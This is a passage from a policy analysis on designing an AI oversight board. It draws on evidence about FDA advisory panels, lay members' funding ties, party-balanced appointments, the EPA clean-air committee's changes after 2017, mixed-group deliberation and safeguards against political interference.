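A panel's vote affects the public only if the agency acts on it. BioWorld reported that the FDA followed its panels' recommendations after 78% of 376 votes between 2008 and 2015, and was more likely to do so when the panel was close to unanimous. The study behind those figures, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found no link between members' conflicts of interest and whether the agency departed from their advice. So the FDA doesn't seem to have corrected for any bias from these conflicts by rejecting the panels' advice more often.

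When the FDA disagreed with its panels in those years, it tended to be stricter than they were. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) found instead that the agency was more willing than its advisers to approve prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. The studies cover different years, and the earlier one also included medical devices, which may explain the difference.

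The FDA's staff and its advisers look at the same trials and would often reach the same conclusion separately, so high agreement between them doesn't prove that the advisers have influence. Agencies can also choose when to consult their advisers. Daval's team found that the FDA consulted its panels less often over time, and that when it approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually did so without reconvening the panel. An AI law could limit this discretion by specifying which decisions must go to the board, as SB 1047 did by requiring the board's approval for regulations.

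### Patients and consumers on expert panels

The best comparison for a civil-rights or community seat on an AI board is probably the FDA's use of lay members. The law requires its drug panels to include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives, usually patients or carers. Some panels have no patient representative, and some patient representatives can't vote, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*.

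There is little evidence on whether lay members change results. Daval's team did not separate lay members' votes from experts' votes. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) didn't measure lay members' influence either in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, but they pointed out that at least 60% of panel votes are not unanimous, so a lay member could sometimes decide a close vote.

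Kanter and Mankowitz investigated who funds the organisations that lay members belong to (Kanter published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter). They checked 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers counted a group as unfunded if they couldn't identify its donors.

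The figures for particular panels are less reliable. Consumer representatives had such ties at 89% of the nervous-system drug panel's meetings. But only 39 people filled that role at 224 meetings across all the panels, so one person who attended repeatedly could account for most of that figure.

These ties often went unmentioned at the meetings. The FDA's disclosure form covers them under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form. The instructions don't mention membership of organisations, so someone who volunteers for a charity could leave out its donors without being dishonest.

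An AI board could easily repeat this mistake, because people tend to assume that only engineers have conflicts of interest. Technology companies fund some digital rights advocacy groups, and catastrophic-risk groups often depend on donors who have invested in AI companies. A disclosure form should therefore ask all nominees to name the funders of any organisation they work or volunteer for.

The FDA's experience doesn't show whether civil-rights seats would work. A patient representative is usually there to describe life with a disease, whereas a civil-rights lawyer would also bring professional knowledge of discrimination law, making her partly a lay member and partly an expert. The case for such a seat has to rest mainly on that knowledge, because nobody has shown how lay members affect a panel's votes.

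### Appointees from the other party

Feinstein and Hemel found that party caps now tend to bring in people who really disagree with the president. Their 2018 study used campaign donations to place 578 appointees to 23 federal agencies on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The table shows the average distance between a president's appointees from his own party and those from the other party.

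| President | Distance between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80 only) | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 1.01 |
| Clinton | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 1.70 |
| Obama (to 2014) | 1.92 |

Feinstein and Hemel tested two explanations for the growing distance. The better one is that presidents ran out of moderates in the other party to appoint. Carter could find moderate Republicans, but by the 1990s few liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats were left. If the cause had instead been senators insisting on genuine members of their own party, the distance should have been greatest when the president's opponents controlled the Senate, and it was not.

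A person's party is still a poor guide to their opinion on AI, so presidents are in much the same position as Carter was. If the parties divide more sharply over AI, a party cap will do more to balance a board.

Donations can't show how commissioners vote. Feinstein and Hemel cite an unpublished 2007 paper by the legal scholar Daniel Ho on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. Ho found that a commissioner's party strongly predicted their votes, even when he compared only commissioners appointed by presidents of the same party. That is good evidence that members from outside the president's party act independently, but it covers one agency at a time when a president couldn't dismiss commissioners at will. Since the Slaughter ruling, a commissioner who votes against the president's wishes risks losing their job.

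Advisory committees have no limit on how many members can come from one party, but they must be fairly balanced. Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, drew a random sample of 2,500 people who had served on these committees between 1997 and 2017 and found donation scores for 1,081 of them. The members with scores leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. The other 1,419 had not donated enough to get a score and may be less partisan, so the committees could be more balanced than this suggests. Even so, presidents have been able to choose sympathetic advisers despite the duty of fair balance.

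Agencies also used policy committees more when their permanent staff disagreed with the president's politics. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that political appointees use committees as a second source of expertise when they distrust those staff. A White House that disliked the federal AI testing centre's findings could similarly set up a panel to dispute them.

### The clean-air committee after 2017

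The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides the most detailed recent example. Its seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises on how much pollution the air may safely contain. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, Trump's first EPA administrator, barred scientists who held EPA grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. Two members left the clean-air committee as a result.

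One defense of the rule is that scientists who rely on an agency for money may hesitate to contradict it. But the rule still allowed people who had worked for the industries the agency regulates. That month Pruitt made Tony Cox the committee's chairman. Cox, a consultant whose past clients included Exxon Mobil and the American Petroleum Institute, replaced an academic epidemiologist whose term was ending.

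In October 2018, Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, dissolved a separate panel of specialists who helped the committee assess fine particles, such as soot. He also replaced every member of the committee except Cox and Mark Frampton, a lung specialist. Four of the five new members worked for state environmental agencies in Republican-controlled states, and two of them had questioned the health case for stricter limits.

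The committee's advice then moved in the direction Wheeler wanted. EPA staff had concluded that long-term exposure to fine particles probably causes cancer, and in April 2019 the committee told Wheeler that their assessment was not comprehensive or systematic enough. That December most members advised him to leave the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and he did. In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed the whole committee. The new committee agreed unanimously that the limit was too weak, and the EPA lowered it to 9 in 2024.

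Two sets of members gave opposite advice on the same question within about two years. Membership was probably a large part of the reason, but the newer studies available to the second committee may also have contributed. It is also hard to tell how much either committee influenced the final limit, since both administrations probably got the advice they wanted.

Wheeler's appointees showed some independence. They asked him to bring back the specialist panel or appoint one with similar expertise, and he refused. Frampton defended the staff's assessment. The law requires at least one member to be a physician, and Frampton met that requirement. The rule may have helped to keep a dissenter on the committee, although Wheeler could have chosen a different physician. The law also requires a member from a state air-pollution agency but sets no maximum, which let Wheeler appoint four.

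The courts were slow to provide a remedy. In April 2020, about eighteen months after Wheeler's appointees joined the committee, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA had not properly justified the ban on grant holders. A federal judge in New York struck down the ban the same year.

A similar funding rule could change who sits on an AI board without mentioning anyone's opinions. If Congress barred people with grants from Coefficient Giving but admitted consultants to AI companies, the rule would exclude many catastrophic-risk researchers and keep people with a more direct interest in the outcome. The opposite rule would favour the researchers, so a fair rule would have to treat both kinds of money alike.

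### How mixed groups deliberate

Supporters of mixed boards hope that members will influence one another as well as cast different votes. Psychologists have good evidence that like-minded groups become more extreme when they talk. In an early experiment, students in Paris who mildly approved of President de Gaulle approved of him more strongly after a discussion, and their mild dislike of the United States also grew. Mock jurors who leaned towards a guilty verdict also became surer of it after discussion.

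The strongest evidence that political mixing helps comes from American appeals courts, where cases are usually heard by three judges assigned more or less at random. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein studied judges' votes in cases about federal agencies' decisions and found that judges followed the politics of their appointing party much more closely when all three had been appointed by the same party. In environmental cases, Richard Revesz found that the party of a judge's two colleagues predicted her vote better than her own party did.

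Random assignment makes these results more convincing than any evidence from the FDA or the EPA, where officials choose the members. But a civil-rights expert on a nine-member board would have eight colleagues, while a judge on these panels has only two. Judges also work from the same statutes and must worry that a higher court will read a colleague's dissent. A lone member of an AI board would have more influence if she could publish her objections and someone outside the board had the power to act on them.

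Mixing people also moderates their opinions more on a new problem than on one they have argued about for years. Boards may therefore benefit most from mixed membership on little-debated technical questions, such as how to test a new kind of AI agent. Members who have argued for a decade about extinction risk from AI are less likely to persuade each other on that subject.

A mixed group may prepare better even if nobody changes their mind. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, mock juries considered a case against a Black defendant. White jurors mentioned more of the facts and made fewer errors on racially mixed juries than on all-white ones. Engineers might plausibly check a model's effects on minorities more carefully if they expected questions from a discrimination lawyer, but an experiment with one-off juries can't show that this would last through years of meetings.

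Voting procedure matters too. In 2007 the FDA switched its panels from voting one member at a time to voting simultaneously. Unanimous votes became less common, and most of the change seems to have come from differences in the discussion before the vote. An AI board could adopt simultaneous voting at no cost, which would make it harder for a famous researcher to sway colleagues by voting first.

### Safeguards against political interference

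In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 11 experts how health agencies could resist political pressure. The experts discussed six disputed episodes from the COVID-19 pandemic, including some under each president. GAO's *Experts Identified Safeguards to Help Selected HHS Agencies* (2023) reports their suggestions without testing or endorsing them, so it offers informed opinion, which is weaker evidence than the voting studies.

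The experts thought a politician could properly ask an agency to hurry or to prioritize a project, but not to distort the science behind a decision. They recommended written policies on scientific integrity, training for staff and political appointees, fewer political appointees, and an official to whom staff could report interference. They also wanted agencies to record how they reach decisions and to let scientists put disagreements in writing. Some warned that openness would slow decisions and discourage people from voicing unpopular opinions.

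An episode at the CDC, which the vaccine committee advises, is particularly relevant to AI testing. By unwritten tradition, the CDC did not show outsiders drafts of its weekly scientific report. In May 2020 it began sharing summaries and drafts with people outside the agency, and a political appointee asked for changes to forthcoming articles. The experts thought a written policy would have given staff something to cite when they refused.

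No law requires the federal AI testing centre to publish its results. A legal deadline for releasing its main findings would protect its work without relying on the courage of individual employees.

The experts also recommended advisory committees as a safeguard, which is hard to reconcile with Feinstein and Hemel's finding that committees tend to follow the president's politics. A committee can still make interference visible. In 2021 the CDC's director partly departed from her vaccine advisers' recommendations on COVID-19 boosters, and because their advice was public, anyone could see the difference and ask her to explain it. But a health secretary who replaces the advisers, as Kennedy did in 2025, may never have to overrule them.
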